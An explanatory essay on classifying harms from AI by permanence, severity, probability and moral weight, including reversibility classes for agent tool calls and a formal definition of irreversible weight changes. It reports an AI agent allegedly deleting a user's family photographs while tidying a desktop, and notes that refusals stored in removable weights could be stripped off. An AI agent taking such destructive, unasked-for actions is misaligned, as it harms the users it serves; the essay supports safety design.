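# Keeping permanence apart from severity, probability and moral weight when labelling harms from AI

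## Four things a label can say about a harm

AI systems can injure people, cost them money, expose their secrets or destroy things they value. Organisations that build, use or regulate these systems label such harms with terms like "severe", "unlikely", "irreversible" and "high priority", which describe different properties. Permanence concerns whether anyone can undo the damage, severity how bad it is, probability how likely it is, and moral weight how much it ought to count when someone has to choose what to do. People can easily confuse these properties, and "irreversible" in particular is easy to hear as "very bad".

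Some classification schemes keep permanence separate. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists reversibility separately from severity and timeframe. Other schemes combine permanence with other factors. One AI provider, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64, and permanence raises a hazard's score.

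### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is an actual injury, loss or damage, such as a burned hand. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot stove. Risk combines a harm's probability and severity, so the same stove poses more risk in a kitchen that toddlers can enter than in a locked one.

These definitions come from safety engineering. The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 puts a step between hazard and harm, called the hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) bases its account of robot safety on this standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on the safety of advanced AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) define risk in the same way.

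Writers on AI are less consistent. Perset and Aranda define an "AI incident" as an event or circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Their hazards include near misses, which are events, and elements of a system's design and training, which are closer to the hot stove. They also use "harm" for both damage that has occurred and damage that might. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found a Microsoft taxonomy that classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and a Google DeepMind paper that uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.

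Confusing a hazard with the harm it could cause can lead to the wrong permanence label. An engineer may be able to install a missing fail-safe in an afternoon, but the damage from the accident it would have prevented may still be irreparable. The hazard can therefore be labelled reversible even when the harm is permanent.

### The four properties

Permanence is the extent to which nobody can restore the state before a harm with the existing means of recovery. Deleting a spreadsheet scores low on permanence if there is a good backup and high if there is none, whether or not the spreadsheet was worth keeping. A permanence class is a label that sorts harms or actions by permanence. The usual classes are reversible, compensable and irreversible, though people dispute how much "irreversible" covers. The compensable class depends on the difference between restoration, which returns the affected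 person or thing to the earlier state, and compensation, which gives something of value in place of the loss. For example, returning a stolen bicycle is restoration, and paying the owner for it is compensation.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, counting both its intensity and the number of people it affects. A broken wrist is more severe than a bruise, and a hundred broken wrists are more severe than one. Some frameworks also count duration, which brings severity much closer to permanence.

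Probability is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period, for example a 2% chance that a particular laptop fails this year. The probability depends on the length of the period. If the laptop has the same independent chance of failing every year, the chance that it fails within ten years is about 18%.

Moral weight is how much a harm should count in deciding what to do, once people know the facts about it. Most people judge a bruise from a boxing match differently from an identical bruise from a stranger's punch in the street. Unlike the other three, moral weight is a value judgement from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) similarly argues that a reasonably complete ethics of risk has to distinguish between risks people take voluntarily, risks imposed on them that they accept, and risks imposed on them that they don't accept. Probabilities and outcomes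 alone do not capture these differences.

Analysts often combine severity and probability into a single figure, the expected harm. They multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where each p is a probability and each s a severity. With deaths as the measure of severity, a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die comes to 0.0005, half as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair to show what the method rules out. Anyone who minimises expected deaths has to prefer the second danger, and so cannot give extra priority to avoiding a disaster that kills fifty people at once, which many would think a reasonable form of caution.

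The figure nonetheless became a common technical meaning of "risk" after the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, introduced it to risk analysis in 1975. The formula has no separate term for permanence, which can affect the result only if someone has already counted it in the severity.

### What a label is for

One use of these labels is keeping records. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, has an entry for an event of 7 February 2026. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov alleged that Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, had deleted about 15 years of family photographs after he asked it to tidy his wife's desktop. (An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, for instance by sending messages or changing files.) The deletion bypassed the computer's Trash folder and ordinary recovery tools failed, according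 to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, but Apple's support staff helped Davidov get the files back through a feature of iCloud, its online storage service. A record like this doesn't need a probability, because the event has already happened. Its severity and permanence still matter to whoever has to repair the damage or compare it with other cases. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing incidents so that they can be compared across countries.

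Labels can also control what an agent does next. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify each action that an agent can take with a tool by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. Software then uses the class to decide whether to ask a person for approval before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi state that the class does not replace an assessment of severity. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and scored each use of a tool from 1 to 10 for risk. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, according to the summary in *Anthropic Reveals How Autonomous AI Agents Really Are In The Wild*. The risk score and the count of irreversible actions are different measurements, since an email to a customer could be irreversible but harmless.

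Governments and companies also have to choose which dangers to prepare for. Many keep a risk register, which Bengio and colleagues define as a repository of risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. They need to estimate how probable each danger is, because they can't prepare equally for everything.

### Categories, levels and quantities

Labels also differ in how much arithmetic they allow. Categories, such as "financial" and "physical", sort harms into kinds without ranking them. Ordinal levels, such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe", rank harms but don't fix the distances between levels. Measured quantities can be compared by subtraction or division. For example, 20,000 households are twice as many as 10,000.

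The psychologist Stevens (1946) gave these distinctions their standard form in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He illustrated the first with the numbers on football players, which serve only as names, and the second with the hardness scale for minerals. He also divided quantities into two kinds, those with an arbitrary zero and those with a true zero. Celsius temperatures have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Lengths have equal steps and a true zero, so 20 metres is twice as long as 10.

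Probability is a quantity, even when people can only estimate it roughly. People usually rate severity in levels, because no common unit covers grief, debt and broken bones. Permanence classes can at most be ranked in levels too, with "irreversible" above "compensable" but no set distance between them.

If someone numbers the levels of severity and probability and multiplies them, the choice of numbers can change which danger ranks as worse. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several ways of numbering a five-level scale, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both preserve the order, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either. Under the first numbering, a danger with very high severity and very low probability scores 5 × 1 = 5, while one with medium severity and low probability scores 3 × 2 = 6 and ranks as worse. Under the second,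 they score 16 × 1 = 16 and 4 × 2 = 8, so the ranking reverses.

The same fault can mislead people who never multiply anything. Krisper gives an example he credits to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, a prominent critic of risk matrices, the grids that turn a frequency level and a severity level into a priority. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating on an American military standard's grid, but the small spill is rated negligible in severity and the large one marginal or critical, so the large one gets the higher priority. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

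Not all statisticians accept the strict version of this rule. Stevens himself conceded that "illegal" averages of ranks often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the four scale types as a guide for statistical software. Even if they are right, a ranking that flips when someone renumbers the levels came from the numbering.

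### Four cases

Four invented cases make it possible to compare the properties side by side.

**Case A.** An office agent emails a memo about parking spaces to a wrong address outside the firm. Nobody can undo the delivery. Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as beyond recovery, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The mistake hardly matters, because the memo contains nothing anyone would want to hide.

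**Case B.** A benefits agency's AI system wrongly stops payments to 20,000 households for three months. The agency later repays all the money, but in the meantime some families borrow at high interest or go short of food, and the repayment does not undo those months of hardship. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action may still cause serious harm and affect people before the compensation arrives.

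**Case C.** An agent deletes the only copy of one family's photographs. This is the same kind of mistake as the Davidov deletion, but there is no copy in iCloud, so the photographs can't be recovered.

**Case D.** An AI-enabled disaster kills a million people, and the society it strikes never recovers. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected harm is ten deaths a year, the same as on a stretch of road where exactly ten people die every year.

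The cases and probabilities in the table are invented. Each probability is the chance of the event in one year for the office, agency, family or society concerned.

| Case | Permanence | Severity | Probability in a year | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Memo to a wrong address | Irreversible | Negligible | 1 in 2 | Slight |
| B. Three months without payments | Compensable | High: hardship in 20,000 households | 1 in 100 | Heavy: they never agreed to bear it |
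| C. The only copy of the photographs | Irreversible | Moderate: a deep loss for one family | 1 in 1,000 | Considerable |
| D. AI-enabled disaster | Irreversible | Extreme | 1 in 100,000 | Very heavy |

Someone could dispute the last column while agreeing with every fact in the others.

Cases A, C and D have the same entry under permanence but different entries in the other three columns, so those entries can't be worked out from permanence alone. Small changes to the cases show that the same is true of the other columns. If the memo goes to the wrong colleague inside the firm, and an administrator withdraws it before anyone opens it, the mistake is as likely, as trivial and as slight in moral weight as before, but it is now reversible. If a new safeguard halves the chance of the disaster in case D, the disaster would still be as severe and as permanent if it happened, and the deaths would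 matter just as much. Very different events can also have the same probability. The chance of case B is 1 in 100, and the chance that the agency's coffee machine breaks down might be the same.

Severity and moral weight are the hardest pair to separate because they rise together in all four cases, but consent can change a harm's moral weight without changing its severity. If the 20,000 households had volunteered to test the payment system after a fair warning that it might fail, three months without money would hurt them just as much, but most people would judge the agency less harshly and give the harm less weight in deciding whether to run the test. If the volunteers had to wait longer, at some point their harm might carry as much moral weight as the original one while being more severe.

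The columns can still be related in practice. Many of the worst harms, deaths above all, are also irreversible. Krisper observes that if two scales always showed the same value, one of them would be enough. A column that only repeats another takes effort and adds little, and a separate label gives readers one more word to misread. The question is what people gain and lose by giving permanence its own column.

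## What it means for a harm to be permanent

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. But Pols and Romijn (2013) note in *Irreversible Social Change* that people could in principle undo the effects of any change, given enough time, energy and resources. So if "irreversible" means impossible to undo even in principle, perhaps no harm is irreversible. Neither sense of the word would be useful for sorting harms.

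Calling a harm permanent requires a standard that specifies which state people would have to restore, how closely, who would do it, with what resources, and within what time. Under such a standard, the fact that no one can recover past time matters much less. For example, a couple who spend July in Greece can't have that July again, but someone who asks whether a holiday booking is reversible only wants to know if the hotel will return the deposit.

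Researchers often don't define what they mean by "irreversible" or "reversible". In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found 91 scientific articles in which one or both concepts were important, and about three quarters of those articles gave no definition.

"Irreversible" means different things in different fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. For example, restoring a file from a backup is irreversible to a physicist because the computer gives off heat, even though the file comes back exactly as it was. Spending on advertising is irreversible to an economist because the firm can't recover the money, but it isn't an irreversible injury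 in the medical sense. A label for harms needs something close to the medical sense, which concerns whether a patient can return to an earlier condition.

### Which state, and how exactly

Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can change the fact that it was built then, but a later government can remove it. A useful label therefore refers to a condition that could hold again, such as land without a road, rather than a past event.

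Reversing a harm may take more than restoring the condition just before it, which is the obvious baseline. A school that wrongly excludes a pupil for a year can return them to the same class, but by then the pupil's friends are a year ahead. It is much harder to put the pupil where they would have been without the exclusion. Sometimes there is no stable state to return to. Pols and Romijn imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and that killing the tigers is the only way to save the antelopes. Both choices lead to an irreversible change, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either. Pols and Romijn therefore want a definition that applies to clear departures from the status quo.

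Whether a harm is permanent also depends on how close the restored state has to be to the original. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, distinguishes the strict identity of a thing from its functional performance, or what it does. Any working kettle can replace a broken office kettle, but a new wedding ring from the same jeweller isn't the ring from the wedding, even if it looks identical. The distinction nearly disappears for digital files, because a perfect copy has the same content and does the same job, so a family can count recovering its photographs from a backup as full restoration.

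Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how a system functions. Pols and Romijn object that such definitions can miss things people value for their own sake. If engineers rebuilt the Eiffel Tower after its destruction, or another large plant-eater took over the Javan rhinoceros's role in its ecosystem, many people would still say the original was gone. The philosopher Robert Elliot went further and compared the restoration of damaged ecosystems to art forgery, as *“Faking nature” revisited* recounts.

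A harm can be reversed more or less exactly. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of wheat flour spilled on a floor. Sweeping up most of it is easy, but finding the last particle is virtually impossible, so the chance of a complete clean-up is a poor measure of how reversible the spill is. If we required perfect reversal, almost every harm would count as irreversible.

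These choices bring values into a label that might look purely factual. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that something qualitatively distinctive has gone and has no real substitute. He adds that this doesn't make the species infinitely valuable. His account explains why a cash payment seems irrelevant, but it covers only losses that people care about. He gives the loss of a wisdom tooth as an example of one they don't care about, since it is irreversible but calls for no special precautions.

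Permanence can stay mostly factual if people choose a standard for recovery before checking whether anyone can meet it. A family may accept scans of its photographs or insist on the original prints. That choice is a value judgment, but whether the scans or prints still exist is a question of fact. In practice, facts and values are hard to separate here. Buhr and colleagues conclude that irreversibility has become what philosophers call a "thick" concept in environmental research, one that both describes and evaluates.

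### Restoration and compensation

Compensation is not restoration, even by the looser, functional standard, because it can be worth having without doing the job of the lost thing. Pols and Romijn borrow an example from Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001), in which bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is not a substitute for it. Even if the bread is worth more than the water, the person who receives it is still thirsty.

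Money can restore what someone has lost or only compensate them for it, depending on the loss. If a bank wrongly takes €500 from a customer and returns €500 the next day, the payment is restoration, because the customer can buy everything they could before and hardly anyone minds getting different banknotes back. If a hospital amputates a patient's wrong leg and pays them €500,000, the payment is compensation, because the patient is still missing the leg.

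American courts use a related idea, "irreparable" harm, when they decide whether to halt a project before a full trial. Sunstein quotes the Supreme Court's remark that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, which is "often permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". The remark combines how long the damage lasts with whether money can make up for it, but money can sometimes make up for a permanent loss. A delivery firm whose van burns out will never get that van back, but the price of a new one may leave the firm no worse off. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein also counts a loss as irreparable if steps can be taken to restore the earlier state but they aren't enough, or if outsiders can't tell whether they are enough.

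### By whom, and at what cost

Nick Davidov needed Apple's help to recover his deleted photographs, so how permanent a loss is can depend on who is trying to undo it. Pols and Romijn build this into their definition. For them, a change is irreversible for a particular party if it meets three conditions:

- its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer;
- the party does not have, and cannot get, the means to undo them;
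- the effects destroy something that the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or create something that it has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

The party can range from one person to all of humanity. Pols and Romijn apply the definition to the 99-year land leases that Tanzania's government gave to foreign investors. The leases may be reversible for the country, which will outlast them, but not for the farmers who used the land. A new law can likewise be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it.

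This definition prevents a powerful organisation from calling a harm reversible just because the organisation could reverse it. But it can also mislead. Someone who receives a ruinous tax bill by mistake may have no way to cancel it, while a clerk at the tax office could do so in a minute. A reader who sees only "irreversible" may conclude that nothing can help, so the label should also say who can reverse the harm.

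A harm can be reversible without ever being reversed. ICRPaedia's *Reversibility* (2019), an entry in an online encyclopedia of radiation protection, distinguishes the two in its glossary for radioactive waste disposal. Reversibility is the ability in principle to reverse a decision, and reversal is the act of doing so. If a clerk can cancel a tax bill but never does, the harm it causes lasts forever even though it is reversible. How long a harm actually lasts is therefore not a reliable guide to its permanence.

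Cost matters because reversing a harm may be possible only at great expense. Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible harms may lie on a continuum, so people need to know how much reversal would cost. Verbruggen also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as an absolute end. He measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. A food company that finds a batch of contaminated soup can withdraw it cheaply while the tins are in the warehouse. Once shops have sold the tins, a recall costs far more, and once customers have eaten the soup, no amount of money can undo that. Cost is a good measure for most of this range, but not for the irreversible end.

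The same cost can also be trivial for one victim and unaffordable for another. A bank would hardly notice a €5,000 bill for recovering data from a damaged disk, but a family facing the same bill might have to give up its photographs.

Economists use "irreversible" more narrowly, to describe a sunk cost, which is money a buyer can't recover. Sunstein's examples include vehicles and office equipment, which usually resell for much less than they cost. If a firm buys a van for €30,000 and could resell it for €24,000, its sunk cost is €6,000. This sense helps explain option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, but it covers only money lost by whoever makes the decision, and a harm may fall on someone else.

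### Within what time

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines irreversibility relative to a time scale. Buhr and colleagues quote the glossaries of its last two completed assessments. In the fifth assessment, a changed state of a system is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. In the sixth, natural recovery must instead take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

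The older comparison, between how long a harm takes to happen and how long recovery takes, works badly outside climate science. A wrist breaks in a fraction of a second and takes about six weeks to heal, so a broken wrist would count as irreversible. The newer definition gives more sensible answers, though they depend on the period that matters to the person. A broken wrist is irreversible for a pianist with a concert on Saturday, but not for someone planning next year's holiday.

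Both versions count only recovery through natural processes. That works for an ice sheet, but a label for harms also has to count repairs made by people. A deleted file won't recover on its own, but a technician may be able to restore it in an hour.

Choosing the time scale can be a moral and political decision. Buhr and colleagues describe two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" time horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of a glacier that would regrow in 500 years is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one. Buhr and colleagues also describe a categorical sense of irreversibility, in which no return is possible on any time scale, and give extinction as an example.

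### A formal definition for AI models

*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) formally defines irreversibility for changes to AI models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When developers train a finished model further, to teach it a new task or make it safer, they usually change these weights. Konduru calls a method of changing a model structurally irreversible if no general procedure can restore the original behaviour afterwards without retraining or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the old weights).

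In symbols, let f₀ be the original model, with weights θ, and let f₁ be the model after training has changed the weights to θ′. The change is structurally irreversible if there is no operation R such that

R(f₁) ≡ f₀

unless R has access to θ. The sign ≡ means that the two models behave in the same way.

Konduru attributes this to the same weights supporting many behaviours at once. New training alters weights that the old behaviours also rely on, and the new weights do not contain enough information to recover the old ones. Developers can avoid this by leaving the original weights, θ, unchanged and putting the new behaviour in a separate set of weights, φ. They can then undo the change by removing φ, which leaves the original model exactly as it was.

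Konduru also proposes a measure of how far an attempt to undo a change has succeeded, called the Recoverability Factor:

RF = 1 − D(f₀, f_rec) / D(f₀, f_adapt)

Here f_adapt is the model after the change and f_rec is the model after the attempt to undo it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the change moved the model 0.8 away from the original and the attempt reduced that distance to 0.2, RF is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A full recovery scores 1, and an attempt that leaves the distance unchanged scores 0. RF falls below zero if the attempt moves the model further from the original, although Konduru gives the range as 0 to 1. If the distance rose to 1.0, RF would be −0.25.

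In Konduru's experiments, removing a separate set of weights restored the original model to within the computer's numerical precision. When the shared weights had changed, a difference remained after the reset.

Structural irreversibility is a property of the method, whereas permanence depends on the means of recovery available in each case. If a checkpoint was saved before the change, the developer can restore the old model, so the change has low permanence even though the method is structurally irreversible.

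The definition also leaves open whether the change is bad, since it refers to two models and an operation but not to which model is better. If a developer trains a model to stop explaining how to make poisons and keeps no checkpoint, the change is structurally irreversible, and most people would welcome it. Training a safe model to start giving such explanations, also without keeping a checkpoint, would be just as structurally irreversible. Easy reversal can be dangerous. If the model's refusals depend on a removable set of weights, anyone who can remove them gets the dangerous model back, with a perfect RF of 1.

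### Hard cases

Deleting a message after someone has read it can often restore their phone to its earlier state, but it can't remove what they now know. This may not matter if the sender only needs to restore a function. If the message contained a password, its owner can choose a new one, and the account is as secure as before even though the recipient remembers the old one. A medical diagnosis can't be replaced in this way, so the patient can't regain their privacy from that reader.

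A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, other people can download them and run the model themselves, and taking down the download page does not remove their copies. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if even the whole of humanity could not meaningfully reverse it. By that standard, publishing weights is reversible, because everyone with a copy could delete it. In practice, no one can find all the copies or make their owners delete them, so once copies have spread, publication is irreversible for the developer and for any government likely to try to reverse it. A developer that withdraws the files before anyone has downloaded them undoes the release completely. An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful, since researchers may be using the copies for valuable work.

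Death is the clearest case of permanence, because no amount of money or time can bring a dead person back. The boundary of death has moved, though. A stopped heart once almost always meant death, but doctors can now sometimes restart one if they reach the patient within minutes. The effects of a death on other people vary. An employer can hire someone else to do the job, and an insurer can replace the lost income, but a child can't get another mother in the same way. Verbruggen's distinction between identity and function explains the difference, since the employer needed the work done and the child needed that particular person.

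Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. A self-learning risk model had helped it choose which applications to check. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. By then, some had lost their homes or their jobs. Courts had also placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, though how far the debts contributed to this is disputed.

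No single label fits all of these losses:

| Effect | What could anyone do about it? | Permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Money that parents wrongly had to repay | The government can return it with interest | Reversible |
| A false fraud record in the authority's files | Officials can correct it | Reversible |
| A home that a family sold to pay the debt | The government can pay for another one, but someone else lives in the old one | Compensable |
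| Years that a child spent away from their parents | A court can reunite the family, but nobody can return the years | Irreversible |

The line between "compensable" and "irreversible" can be uncertain, as in the last two rows. A family that loved its old home might say that no payment could make up for losing it, and the government could also offer money for the lost years. The line depends partly on whether people accept the payment as adequate.

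The single entry of "compensable" for case B, the three months without payments, covers a similar mixture of reversible and irreversible effects.

Permanence is a property of each effect of an event, so a record of the Dutch scandal needs separate entries for the money, the files, the homes and the children. If the whole event took the label of its most permanent effect, every event would be irreversible, because every event uses up time that nobody can return. Labelling it by its most important effect would require someone to judge which effect was worst before judging permanence.

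## Reversibility classes for the actions of AI agents

An event can have both permanent and reversible effects, but software that controls an AI agent needs a single reversibility class for each action before the agent takes it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi give each action the class of its least reversible effect. They count only effects within a declared boundary, such as the contents of a file or a database, so the time an action takes does not make it irreversible.

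The classes apply to tool calls, which are an agent's requests to other programs, such as a request to delete a file. The software assigns each call a class before the call goes through. The class assumes that the call will do what the agent requested, so it does not cover a faulty tool that deletes the whole folder instead. Some earlier researchers penalised agents in training for irreversible actions, whereas this scheme labels the agent's tools without changing the agent.

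### The five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed in advance |
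| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Emailing a customer | Never act without permission |

R1 requires a return to the same state as before, while R2 requires only a state that is close enough. In one trial, deleting a newly created database table left behind an empty internal table, so the database was not quite identical to the original and R2 fits better than R1. R2 is therefore broader than compensation in the strict sense, because it also includes nearly complete restoration.

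R3, the least tidy class, covers both damage that takes outside help to repair and all changes to access rights, passwords, the availability of a service and physical objects. Removing a colleague's access to a folder is therefore R3 even if the agent could restore it in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines two different things. They probably included these changes because such changes can do a lot of damage. If so, the scale partly measures severity as well as permanence.

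### Restoration, disclosure and unknown actions

Exact restoration has three requirements:

- There must be a complete record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal, meaning the person or agent whose access is in question, must be able to put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

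Suppose an agent changes the figures in a private budget. A log of every change may meet the first requirement, but it doesn't give the agent permission to restore the old figures. If a supplier has already read the new figures, the supplier will still know them after the agent restores the old ones.

For this reason, deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4. An organisation using the scheme can lower the class of other actions if it documents a reason, but not the class of a disclosure. Incidental notifications are an exception. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically notifies the guests, the class depends on whether the agent can restore the calendar entry. This exception is hard to justify on grounds of permanence, because a guest can learn as much from a notification as from an email. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

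The software also assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise. This is a cautious default, but R4 can then mean either that nobody can undo the action or that nobody has checked. A useful record would also give the reason for the class.

Some tools can be harmless or harmful, depending on their inputs. The software starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only if the inputs match a narrow form known to be safer. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call functions that change it, so the first word alone does not justify R0.

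### Classifying the memo and the photographs

In case A, an office agent emails a memo about parking spaces to a wrong address outside the firm. The software recognises the tool, so the default for unknown calls doesn't apply. The call adds a message to the sender's own mailbox and delivers the memo to an outsider. The agent can delete the message from the mailbox, but the delivery is a disclosure, which is R4. The call takes the class of its less reversible effect, so it is R4.

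In case C, an agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs. No outsider receives anything, so the software has to work through the classes:

1. The photographs existed before the call and don't afterwards, which rules out R0.
2. There is no copy, which rules out R1.
3. No further step would produce an equivalent that the family would accept, which rules out R2.
4. R3 would apply if a person or an outside process could still recover the files. Apple's staff did this for Nick Davidov, so his deletion was R3. In case C nobody can, so the deletion is R4.

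The memo and the photographs belong in the same class, although one loss is trivial and the other is deep, because the scale measures permanence. Nobody can take the memo back from its recipient, just as nobody could take back a medical file sent to the same address. If the memo had a lower class because its contents were dull, the class would be measuring importance. A firm that wants its agent to send trivial emails freely needs a separate label for severity.

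A backup made beforehand can change the reversibility class of the deletion, but not that of the memo. If the software copies the photographs and confirms that the copy exists, the deletion becomes R1. If the copying fails, the deletion stays at R4.

Waghmare and Sufi do not use reversibility in place of severity because they are different properties, and an action in a low class isn't necessarily safe. Anthropic's study of agent use, which scores risk from 1 to 10, contains examples of mismatches in both directions. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, but a reminder to an outside guest is R4. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, one of the higher scores, but looking up a record inside a hospital is R0 because it changes nothing.

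### How far people agree on the classes

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft reversibility classes for 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called MCP. Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in class R4.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence:

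| Draft class | Tools | Share of all tools | Tools that Sufi rated | Ratings that matched the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Of the ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Agreement was good at the two ends of the scale but very low for R1, where Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools to a higher class. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, so it overstates the disagreement across the whole collection. If the rated tools are typical of their classes, about 74% of all 536 draft classes would match the ratings.

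Neither figure shows how accurate the classes are. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi state that this is not independent agreement. Some of the AI's proposals were wrong. For example, it recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that saves the results to a file.

Other differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. Two people who know exactly what a tool does can still choose different classes if only one of them counts help from the IT department.

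Independent raters also disagree about permanence. For *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) asked trained annotators to label recordings of tasks in phone apps. The first two annotators chose the same reversibility category in only 55.5% of cases, but they agreed on the overall level of impact in 95.0%. They judged the level of impact by whether they would let an agent do the task alone, want to confirm it first or insist on doing it themselves.

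People may find it easier to agree on how much an action matters than on whether anyone can undo it. Part of the difference in agreement could be due to chance, because the annotators chose from five reversibility categories but only three levels of impact. The reversibility categories also overlap. If an app lets people retract a message for two minutes, the message fits both the category for actions with a time limit and the one for actions that become harder to reverse at later stages.

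Zhang and colleagues started with three categories and added more after 12 experts in workshops found reversibility more complicated. They also created a separate label for effects that remain after a reversal, such as the confirmation emails from a cancelled order. Annotators agreed on that label in 90.5% of cases. Splitting permanence into narrower questions may therefore make parts of it easier to judge.

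### Why existing tool labels are not enough

Many tools already carry labels about their effects. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the MCP standard, describes four hints that a tool's developer can provide:

- whether the tool only reads information;
- whether its changes are destructive;
- whether it is safe to repeat a call;
- whether the tool deals with outside systems.

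None of these hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. The closest one covers destructive changes, but deleting a file is destructive even if there is a perfect backup. The hints may also be false, so software has to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a source it trusts.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes to see how much information was missing. They put read-only tools in R0 and any other tool that deals with outside systems in R4. They put the remaining tools in R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they weren't. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 ended up in a different class from the draft, 85 higher and 33 lower. The 118 include all 13 tools that the draft put in R2, because no combination of hints leads to R2.

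Some of these differences would change what an agent may do without approval. If software required approval from R2 upwards, 41 tools would need it under the hints but not under the draft, and 20 would need it under the draft but not under the hints. Nobody has established which is right about each tool, so these numbers are not counts of errors in the hints.

### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

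Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the recovery methods worked. In one set of trials, an agent edited a text file after the test software had saved a copy. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the edit on four versions of the file, and each method gave the same result on all four.

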